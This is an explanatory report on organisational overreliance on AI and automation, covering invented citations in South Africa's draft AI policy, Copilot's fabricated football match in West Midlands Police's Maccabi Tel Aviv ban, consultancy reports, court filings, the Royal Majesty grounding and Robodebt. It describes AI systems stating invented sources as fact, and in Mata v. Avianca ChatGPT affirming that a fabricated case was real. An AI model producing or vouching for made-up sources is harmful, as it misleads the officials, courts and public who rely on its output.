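# Overreliance on AI in organisations: how unchecked outputs cause harm without malicious intent

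## What does it mean to rely on AI too much?

Overreliance on AI means accepting or acting on an automated output that is wrong, or relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists and engineers studied the problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed, usually with one operator and one machine. In an organisation, the error can also spread when an employee passes an output along without checking it, colleagues build on it, and the organisation acts on it or publishes it under its own name. This can harm people even though nobody involved intended to.

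South Africa's draft national AI policy is one example. After Cabinet approved the draft, the government published it in the official Gazette on 10 April 2026 for public comment until 10 June, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by the state news agency SAnews. About two weeks later, the news outlet News24 found that several academic journals in the reference list were "completely fictitious", according to the technology news site ITWeb. The civil rights group Article One found that at least six of the 67 sources were invented, iAfrica reported. The responsible department conceded discrepancies but at first maintained that they did not affect the policy's substance, according to African Insider. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. In his statement, reprinted by the law firm Fasken in *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), he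 said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI had generated the citations and nobody had properly verified them. He did not name the tool or the drafter.

If he is right, the failure began with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text and that produces text in reply to a request. LLMs sometimes present a false statement or an invented source as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. Verification, which means testing an output against evidence that does not come from the system that produced it, would have caught the error. The drafters could have checked the references in a library catalogue, rather than by asking the same chatbot whether they were real. Nobody verified them, and Cabinet's approval and publication in the Gazette then gave the list the authority of the state. There is no sign of malice. Malatsi later faulted the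 drafters for using AI without declaring it, but that is a complaint about candour, and anyone who wanted to deceive the public would be unlikely to cite journals that readers could easily look up. Similar false citations had already appeared in government documents in the United States, Australia and Canada.

### Two meanings of "misuse"

The word "misuse" can describe overreliance on AI, but in AI policy it usually means deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail under malicious use. It discusses overreliance in a separate section, among the risks to human autonomy.

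In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, misuse does not require bad intent. This usage goes back to *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. The paper defined *use* as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for the cruise and disengages it for the landing. *Misuse* meant overreliance, as when a ship's crew follows the automated position display and stops looking at the buoys.

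*Disuse* is the neglect of automation that could have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley traced it mostly to false alarms. Designers set alarms to miss as few faults as possible and forget how rare faults are. Suppose a fault occurs in one check out of 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases. In a million checks, it sounds 99 times for a real fault and 9,999 times when there is no fault. An operator who learns that only about one alarm in a hundred is real will understandably start to ignore them.

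*Abuse* is the only one of the four terms that describes what designers and managers do, rather than operators. They commit it when they automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it. One of Parasuraman and Riley's cases was a transit authority that refused its train drivers manual control in bad weather, a policy that contributed to a collision. They added that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which makes it perhaps the most useful of the four terms for thinking about organisations. For example, a manager who asks one person to approve several hundred AI-written letters a day has more or less decided that nobody will read them, even if every letter is formally approved.

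### Overreliance and its relatives

Parasuraman and Riley wrote of the misuse and disuse of automation. Researchers on AI advice mostly call these overreliance and underreliance. Underreliance means rejecting or neglecting an automated output that is right. The goal is appropriate reliance, in which people accept outputs that are right and reject those that are wrong.

In this report, reliance is a behaviour. It can differ from trust, which is an attitude, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available. This matters in offices, where staff who say in a survey that they distrust a chatbot may still paste its answers into a report.

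Two tendencies push people towards overreliance, though they overlap a good deal and some researchers would treat them as one. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information or one's own judgment. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has usually worked.

The resulting mistakes come in two kinds. In a commission error, someone follows an automated output that is wrong. For example, a doctor prescribes the dose that the software recommends, and the dose is too high. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the same software gives no warning about a dangerous combination of drugs and the doctor assumes the combination is safe. The South African references were a commission error. Omission errors are harder for an organisation to discover afterwards because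 there is no faulty output on file to find.

### Measuring reliance

Some common measures record only how far people move towards advice. One is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the AI's. Another is the weight of advice, which uses a continuous scale. For example, someone who estimates 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the way and scores 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes both measures and treats appropriate reliance as harder to measure, because it requires both following good advice and resisting bad advice.

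Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this. A participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. When the first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on herself, so the measures exclude those cases, leaving four possible outcomes.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
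| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

The first measure, *relative AI reliance*, is the share of their own errors that people corrected when the advice was right, which is the first row divided by the sum of the first two. The second, *relative self-reliance*, is the share of their own right answers that they kept when the advice was wrong, which is the third row divided by the sum of the last two. For example, an insurance assessor might work through a batch of claims in this way. On 20 of them she is wrong and the AI is right, and she changes her mind on 12, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. On another 10 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 7, so her relative self-reliance is 70% and her rate of overreliance is the remaining 30%.

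Either number alone would mislead, because somebody who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and somebody who always ignores it scores the reverse. If a person switches to the AI's answer at a fixed rate, regardless of its quality, the two numbers add up to 100%, so only a sum above that shows any ability to tell good advice from bad. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, participants who received advice without explanations scored about 30% and 72%, which means they switched almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

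The measures need a known right answer and a first answer that the person gave before seeing the AI's, and offices seldom have either. The second is often missing because an LLM writes the first draft. Whoever used one for the South African bibliography probably had no list of references of their own to compare with its output. Researchers have not settled on these measures either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats them as one of three main approaches and finds little research on whether any of the three holds up across domains. Labels are also inconsistent. One scheme in the review uses "beneficial over-reliance" for the first row of the table, where a person wisely takes good advice.

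### Why a bad outcome does not prove overreliance

A person can accept a wrong output without relying on the AI more than it deserves, and can rely on it too much even when its output is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call reliance *outcome-graded* when it is judged by whether the AI turned out to be right, and *strategy-graded* when it is judged by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person at the time of the decision.

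They think outcome grading makes a poor definition of appropriate reliance. Nobody can apply it until the result is in, and a patient who went to the best doctor in the world did nothing wrong if the treatment then failed. Identical decisions can also be graded differently. Suppose an AI rates two loan applicants with the same particulars as unlikely to default, and only one repays. Under outcome grading, a loan officer who approved both relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other. In their sharpest example, a person who is right 60% of the time works with a system that is right 99.999% of the time. Unsure of a case, she takes the system's answer, which happens to be wrong. This is overreliance under outcome grading but sound under strategy grading, which is surely the better verdict.

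A perfect record under outcome grading does not guarantee good work either. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let anyone tell when it is right. With its help, a user who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82%, and a user who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%. Both follow the AI exactly when they should, but the second still gets 45% of cases wrong.

Strategy grading can become an excuse, because "the system is better than our staff on average" sounds like a defence of almost anything. Fok and Weld therefore ask what information the expectation should rest on. A camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but often goes wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there and leave it alone elsewhere. Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between random and systematic errors. If errors are random and leave no trace, a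 person can do no better than follow whichever is more accurate on average, the AI or their own judgement, but judging case by case can help when errors follow a pattern.

By April 2026 several governments had already been embarrassed by invented references, so a drafter had reason to doubt an AI-generated reference list, however good the rest of the text was. Publishing the list unchecked would have been overreliance even if all 67 sources had existed.

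### What changes when an organisation relies

Bengio and colleagues give the broadest recent assessment of automation bias, the tendency behind many of these errors. They define it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and they conclude that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They give no single figure for its size, which appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, for example, people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when correcting took extra effort. They also note that independent researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice, and that long-term studies are scarce. So although the evidence that the bias exists is fairly strong, estimates of its size in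 an ordinary workplace are mostly guesswork.

Most of that evidence concerns individuals who are looking at an output and know that it came from a machine. In an organisation, people often don't know this. Malatsi described one such case in a September 2026 interview, excerpted in iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. He said his office had reviewed the substance of the draft closely from the first version on but had taken the references as given, because it assumed that honest officials do not rely on AI without declaring it. Nothing in his account suggests that his office consulted a chatbot, but by relying on its drafters it also relied on whatever had produced the citations.

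A few years earlier, a busy minister's office could reasonably have focused on the policy and left the references unchecked, because human drafters often garble references but rarely invent whole journals. LLMs changed which errors were likely in a bibliography but not how it looked, and the office kept reading it in the old way. Each later reader had less reason than the last to doubt the list as it passed through a department, a minister and Cabinet. The organisation as a whole can rely on AI too much even if no single reader has a strong automation bias.

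Correcting an error also causes more work and disruption the later it is caught. A drafter who catches a false reference can delete it. Once the Gazette had printed the policy, the government needed a second notice, dated 12 June, to withdraw it formally. Malatsi now aims to have a new draft ready for Cabinet by the end of March 2027. The World Bank, citing the withdrawal, left South Africa off its map of economies with a national AI strategy.

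Relying on the same AI can also lead many organisations to make the same mistake. Two officials who work from memory will usually make different mistakes, so one has a fair chance of catching the other's. If they consult the same model, both may receive the same wrong answer, and so may their counterparts in other ministries and firms. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can affect whole sectors, because a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it.

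## How do unchecked AI outputs get into official documents?

The public knows little about how the false references got into South Africa's draft policy, but much more about a decision in Birmingham, England. In October 2025 the city barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. Somebody in the force had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built on LLMs, and its false answers ended up in the force's written advice. MPs and the police inspectorate have since reconstructed much of what happened, and their account shows how an unchecked output spreads and how hard it is to tell what difference it made.

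### Four weeks in October

Birmingham City Council licenses matches at Aston Villa's ground. It takes advice from a safety advisory group, a panel of police and other local bodies. The police run a match operation through a gold commander, who sets the strategy, a silver commander, who plans the tactics, and bronze commanders, who each handle one part.

The force had grounds for rating the match, due on 6 November, as high risk. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a cross-party inquiry by MPs, officers had intelligence in early September that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". Officers also remembered serious disorder when Legia Warsaw's fans visited in 2023. Even so, at first they planned for the Israeli fans to attend.

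That changed after 1 October, when an officer from the force held a video call with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. There was significant disorder around that match. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer disposed of the handwritten notes after turning them into an email. As a result, the head of the police inspectorate, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. The commanders agree they said they would never want Maccabi in Amsterdam again. They later told the MPs that they had meant the confrontation between the fans and local people, not only the fans' behaviour.

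On 7 October the silver commander briefed the safety advisory group in person. Cooke reviewed the recording and found the briefing materially accurate, apart from a colleague's slip about the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam. The next day the gold commander asked the group to review whether away fans should attend. The group's chair replied on 9 October that there had been "challenge" to the idea and asked for a clearer rationale.

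The gold commander answered on 10 October with a letter saying that the Amsterdam disorder was well organised and aimed at Muslim communities, and that people had been thrown into the river. Cooke found that the letter contained inaccurate statements and gave an unbalanced picture of who had done what. The Home Affairs Committee later learned that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search.

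On 16 October the force briefed the group again, this time without repeating the letter's false claims, and the group advised Aston Villa to give the visitors no tickets. The prime minister called this the wrong decision. Under heavy public criticism, the chair arranged to reconsider the matter on 24 October and asked the police to put their case in writing. The silver commander wrote a report of eight or nine pages, with approval from the most senior level of the force, and the group kept the ban.

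The report held far more material than the briefings, and more errors. Cooke listed eight.

| What the force wrote on 24 October | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200; the force's own notes had about 2,000 |
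| More than 200 visiting fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one alleged assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
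| They threw members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

### Did AI cause the ban?

The invented West Ham match, the best-known error in this list, could not have been the reason for the safety advisory group's original decision, although press coverage often presents it as the reason for the ban. The match appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group made its decision, and Cooke found that the oral briefing on 16 October contained none of the new errors in that report. At most, the match helped to keep an existing ban in place.

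The false match may have circulated earlier inside the force. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who took command of the operation on 17 October, told the Home Affairs Committee that officers had presented their internet research at the first gold meeting, when they still expected to receive the fans. He meant this as a defence, since it would show that nobody had gone looking for the match to justify a ban. If he is right, the false match was in the force's files for weeks without anyone noticing the error. But in the same answer he wrongly said that the force had not used AI, so his account of the search calls for some caution.

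The claims about Amsterdam matter more, because some of them reached the chair before the decision. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims came from a Copilot query. It also found that senior officers later repeated the false information to the safety advisory group and Parliament. The committee has not published the confidential evidence or said which claims came from Copilot. A month earlier, Cooke had traced only the West Ham match to AI.

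The force had given a different account of Amsterdam. Craig Guildford, then its chief constable, said the Dutch commanders themselves had described the attacks on Muslims and the people in the river. The officer's handwritten notes might have shown whether the Dutch had said this or somebody had added it later from a chatbot's answer. Without the notes, the question may never have a firm answer.

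People also made some of the errors without AI. Guildford told the MPs that the figure of 5,000 was the silver commander's professional assumption about how many officers four days of policing would take. The Dutch commanders gave the inspectors a different explanation, saying they remembered mentioning 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the Home Affairs Committee that the figure of 500–600 fans probably came from someone adding 50 to 70 fans involved in the trouble to about 400 others, whom the police had protected from an ambush outside a casino. His explanation may be wrong, given what the MPs later learned about Copilot. A reader couldn't tell from the report's text whether an error came from a hallucination, a garbled phone call or a bad sum.

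Cooke's main finding was that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. The force consulted the Dutch police about Maccabi's fans but not the police in other places where the club had played more recently. According to *West Midlands Police*, the Hansard record of a Commons debate, the home secretary named Greece, Ukraine and Denmark as countries where those matches had gone more peacefully. The force also did not consult representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community until after it had made its recommendation.

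The ban would likely have happened without Copilot. The force had the Dutch remark, the local threats and the memory of Legia Warsaw, and it had formed its preference by 8 October, two days before the first letter known to contain AI material. The AI errors probably made a weak case look stronger and more detailed. Confirmation bias and overreliance can also reinforce each other, since people have little reason to check an answer they expect. Neither inquiry tested whether this happened here, so it remains an inference.

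Cooke found no evidence of antisemitism, political interference or malign intent in any officer's actions. The MPs saw no evidence of a conspiracy, but they could not rule out political pressure, and they concluded that the force had selected some of its evidence to justify the ban. Selecting evidence in this way is worse than carelessness, but less serious than deliberately inventing a football match.

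### How the errors got past the checks

An officer first looked for Maccabi's previous visits to Britain in a system that police football officers across the country use to share reports on past matches, and found nothing. Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the officer then "basically googled" it, but that account later turned out to be wrong about which tool the officer had used. Mark Roberts, a chief constable who gave evidence with Guildford, explained that officers file reports on the shared system when there are incidents of note, and they had recorded none for Maccabi.

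One MP, Paul Kohler, asked whether the empty record was itself the answer. It probably was, because the club had played in Britain and the lack of any record was mild evidence that those visits had gone quietly. Lord Mann said the most recent was a match at Chelsea, which he attended and which drew about 3,000 travelling fans. The force treated the empty record as missing information, and a chatbot asked for missing information will usually produce some.

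The fabricated match would ordinarily have had to go through the force's intelligence staff. O'Hara told MPs that specialists assess each item, look for corroborating sources and give it a handling code. For the real match, the force had also appointed a bronze commander solely for intelligence. The most important document in the case was the report of 24 October, but Cooke found that this commander had no part in preparing it and that some of its contents had never gone through the intelligence structure.

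The recommendation then went to the safety advisory group. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group's members for accepting it on so little evidence that they had to ask for more justification afterwards, although the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. Asking for more detail can be a poor substitute for checking. Each request from the chair produced a longer document with more false claims, and a reader could easily have taken the extra detail as reassurance. However, Cooke thought the force had argued so emphatically, and sent so many senior officers to the meetings, that members had little choice but to agree.

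Other people who might have caught the errors also relied on the force. The national football policing unit reviewed the decision at the force's request, and Guildford cited its support. The elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, told the MPs he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from the official Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence.

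The false claims then spread beyond the meeting. An officer told the inspectors that the force had drawn its main media messages from the silver commander's report. In November O'Hara repeated the claim about 500–600 fans in a letter to Parliament. *The Sunday Times* eventually asked the Dutch police, who said they did not recognise parts of the report.

Any of these people could have made a phone call and learned that the match was invented. Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, told the Commons that London's Metropolitan Police would have known at once that it had never policed such a match, according to Hansard's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026). In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Craig Guildford* (2026), the policing minister said that officers should thoroughly "sense check" AI output before they use it. That advice is too weak for an error like this one. West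 Ham is a real club that plays in European competitions, and the invented match came with a date and a tournament name. Because the match made sense, only a source other than Copilot could have exposed the error.

### The denials

The force was also careless about establishing where the error came from. On 1 December 2025 Guildford admitted to the Home Affairs Committee that the match was fictitious. He blamed "social media scraping", denied that anyone had done an AI search and said the mistake made no material difference to the document.

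He returned on 6 January 2026 and gave a new explanation, that an officer had used Google. When Bradley asked whether this meant Google's AI function, he answered that he had been told it was just a search. "We do not use AI," he told the Home Affairs Committee. The force told the press something similar. The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* quotes it as describing a simple internet search "without the use of AI".

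Meanwhile, someone in the force had told the inspectors that the match came from Copilot and was "an AI hallucination". On 12 January Guildford wrote to the MPs to correct his evidence. In the letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament after admitting a major and controversial policy*, he said he had found out about Copilot's role the previous Friday, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate.

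The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. The force had not authorised the use of Copilot, and whoever used it had not at first told him or O'Hara. But other people in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs faulted him for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He had twice passed on what colleagues told him, on a point Parliament had asked about, without reaching the person who had typed the query. South Africa's minister made a similar assumption when he trusted officials to declare any use of AI. Banning a tool, or not authorising it, may make this worse, because staff who use it anyway have a reason to keep quiet.

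On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he has since retired. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence by its update of 26 August 2026, and has notified five people that they are under investigation. Three of them, Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member, may have committed gross misconduct, the more serious category. The allegation against the staff member is that they took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The notices are not findings, and there may be no hearings.

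The IOPC says in the same update that the briefing of 24 October underpinned the decision to ban the fans. By Cooke's chronology, the ban was already in place, so the briefing could only have underpinned the decision to keep it. The difference may matter a good deal to those under investigation.

In October 2026 the IOPC urged police chiefs to review their AI policies, warning that officers risked "accidental" misconduct. Nine days later it announced an investigation into a detective's alleged misuse of AI in criminal cases.

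### Reports that clients paid for

A government that hires a consultancy is partly paying it to check the work, but in 2025 two governments found that they could not rely on those checks.

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that applies penalties to jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book she had not written. He then found about 20 errors, including a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and Deloitte agreed to forgo the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed.

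The second case was in Canada, where Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan of more than 500 pages. In November 2025 a local news site, *The Independent*, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations, some of which credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations, not to write the report.

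Both clients received much the same reassurance, that the references were wrong but the advice was sound. This could be true, because consultants often reach their conclusions through interviews and data and add the literature afterwards, so a false reference may have had no influence on the advice. But in that case the client had been reading the references as evidence when they didn't support the advice. The false references also cast doubt on the rest of the report, because a reader can look up a book in a minute but has no such quick way to check a summary of forty interviews.

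In both cases an outsider found the errors after publication. Rudge knew the field well enough to be surprised by a title, and the journalists were looking for errors. Such discoveries depend on luck and interest, so the known cases probably reflect which reports attract suspicious readers more than which firms are careless. Some searchers also have a commercial interest. GPTZero, which has publicised false references in several reports, sells tools for detecting AI-generated text and gains business when the problem looks common. Its findings can still be right, and anyone can check them by looking for the cited sources, but its choice of targets is no basis for estimating how common the problem is.

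### Why do lawyers do it?

Invented sources should be rarest in court, because lawyers can look up a case in a database within seconds, answer personally for what they sign, and face opponents who have every reason to check their work.

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The brief relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. A second lawyer signed the brief without reading the cases, because he trusted his colleague. The case got worldwide publicity, which gave other lawyers a clear warning.

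Later cases resemble Birmingham more closely, because the false citations passed between colleagues. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, a lawyer used AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who used it to write a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. The retired judge handling the matter wrote in May 2025 that the brief had persuaded him, or nearly so, until he tried to look up the decisions. If he had not checked, he might have cited invented decisions in his own order. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

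An English solicitor in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* relied on legal research that his client had done. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. In its June 2025 ruling, the High Court warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a criminal investigation.

Some judges have concluded that fines do not work. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers at a large firm from *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit, after one of them added ChatGPT's citations to a colleague's draft without checking them. The judge wrote that if fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be so many cases to cite. Even the most expensive firms have had similar problems. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a court over one of its filings.

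In these cases, checking was easy and the penalties fell on individuals. This counts against the simple explanation that people fail to check because checking is too hard or because they face no consequences. The division of labour is probably part of the explanation, since the lawyer who signs a document assumes that the lawyer who drafted it has read the cited cases. Later parts of this report cover the workplace pressures that make this assumption tempting.

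### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It held just over 100 decisions in May 2025 and several hundred by the end of the year. Newspapers often cite the total as evidence that the problem is getting worse.

The total of such a list can only go up, so the pace of new entries is more informative. But even the pace doesn't show how common the errors are, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. If they prepare 1,000 in one year, 2% of these contain an invented case and courts notice half of those, the database gains 10 entries. If they prepare 10,000 the next year, only 0.5% contain an invented case and courts, now alert, notice 80% of those, the database gains 40. The number of new entries has then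 quadrupled even though the error rate has fallen by three quarters.

The count also misses false citations that nobody noticed, those that a lawyer quietly withdrew, and those in cases that settled before a judge wrote anything, so the problem could be worse than it suggests. Many entries concern people who represent themselves, often without access to a legal database or any professional duties, so a rise in their numbers would be weak evidence about law firms.

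The database shows that invented cases have kept reaching judges, some of them from well-resourced firms, long after *Mata v. Avianca* made the danger widely known. It cannot show whether lawyers are becoming more or less careful. That would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year.

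## What happened with earlier automated systems?

Organisations acted on wrong automated outputs long before LLMs existed. Official inquiries have examined some of those failures far more thoroughly than anyone has yet examined a chatbot's failures. In 1995, a cruise ship ran aground after its officers failed to use a working check that was available to them. In Australia, the government removed a check on benefit debts to save money. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted people who could not check the figures used against them.

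### The *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers believed they were about 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

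The autopilot took the ship's position from a satellite (GPS) receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the receiver's aerial cable came loose, according to an NTSB (1997) letter about the accident. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and compass heading. These estimates leave out wind and current, so the error grew for a day and a half. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the switch, and it steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

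The receiver did give a warning, chirping for one second and then displaying the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches square. It could also have set off a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters, although they knew what the letters meant. The autopilot's makers said the shipbuilding project had told them that a second system would back up the GPS, but not that the GPS would fall back on dead reckoning.

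That second system was Loran-C, which calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land and so was unaffected by the GPS fault. The navigator compared the two shortly after departure, found them within a mile of each other, and then plotted the hourly positions from GPS alone. The cable came loose soon after his comparison. The chief officer testified that he compared them twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error that had been growing for more than 24 hours. The second officer, who had the watch when the ship grounded, said he did not normally use Loran-C to check the GPS.

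The captain often visited the bridge and compared the positions on the chart with the map on the radar screen, and they agreed. But both came from the GPS receiver, which was wrong, so the comparison could not reveal the error. He also asked his officers whether they had seen the buoys that marked the route. He took their answers as visual confirmation, but those answers also relied on the GPS position. The chief officer had picked up an object on radar at about the expected time and place and taken it for the first buoy. He did not mention that glare from the setting sun had kept him from seeing it. The second officer said he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He explained later that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy.

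There was plenty of evidence that the ship was in the wrong place. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then some high red lights, probably from radio towers on Nantucket that ships in the traffic lanes can't usually see. A few minutes before the grounding, they reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, someone had also left the depth alarm set at zero instead of three metres, so it could not warn of shallow water.

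The NTSB named the watch officers' overreliance on automation as a probable cause, alongside the cruise line's poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. The officers seem to have kept relying on the automation because the screen looked normal and each odd sight had some harmless explanation. The second officer's answer about the buoy was false, but he apparently believed that the ship was where he said it was. Nobody gained from the error, and the ship ran aground on the shoal before anyone had a reason to hide it.

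### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used it to claim A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office, however, holds a figure for the whole year. Under the scheme, the benefits agency compared this yearly figure with the earnings people had reported. If the two did not match and the person did not supply better records, the agency's system divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the earnings for every fortnight.

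Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $200. (The real rates were different, but the method was the same.) A woman works for half the year, earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

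| During the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $600 | $200 |
| Correct benefit in total | $7,800 | $2,600 |
| Debt | None | $5,200 |

Her tax record and the arithmetic were accurate. The debt came entirely from assuming that she earned the same amount all year. The method would have given the right answer for someone who did earn $1,000 every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely among people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely among students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The method was therefore least accurate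 for many of the people most likely to claim.

Before the scheme, staff usually asked employers for payroll records when the figures did not match. This took time, and they handled about 20,000 cases a year. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. The savings depended on passing the work to the recipients, who had to find payslips or bank statements for jobs they had sometimes left years earlier. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the government used the average and could pass the debt to a private collector. Some people paid money they did not owe. This was also overreliance, though a fairly reasonable kind, since most people expect the government to calculate debts correctly.

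The government had repeated legal warnings about averaging. In 2014, before the scheme began, its lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the following year left this out. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears disputes over benefits, then rejected averaged debts in many individual cases. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, describes how the scheme continued regardless. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the government did not lodge appeals, which would have risked a public ruling. The government could therefore cancel one person's debt and keep using the method on everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, but officials left the advice in draft.

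Robodebt stopped only after the government conceded a court case in November 2019. The government later settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, devoted a section of its report to the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme. These included lawyers, the tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

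Some of what Holmes found went beyond overreliance. She concluded that Cabinet had been given a misleading account of the proposal and that officials had deliberately misled the Ombudsman when he investigated in 2017. According to the commission's statement in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023), a sealed chapter recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. A junior employee who believed the averaged figures was relying too much on a system, but an official who had read the legal advice and kept quiet knew the figures had no legal basis and went on using them because the budget depended on the savings.

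### Horizon

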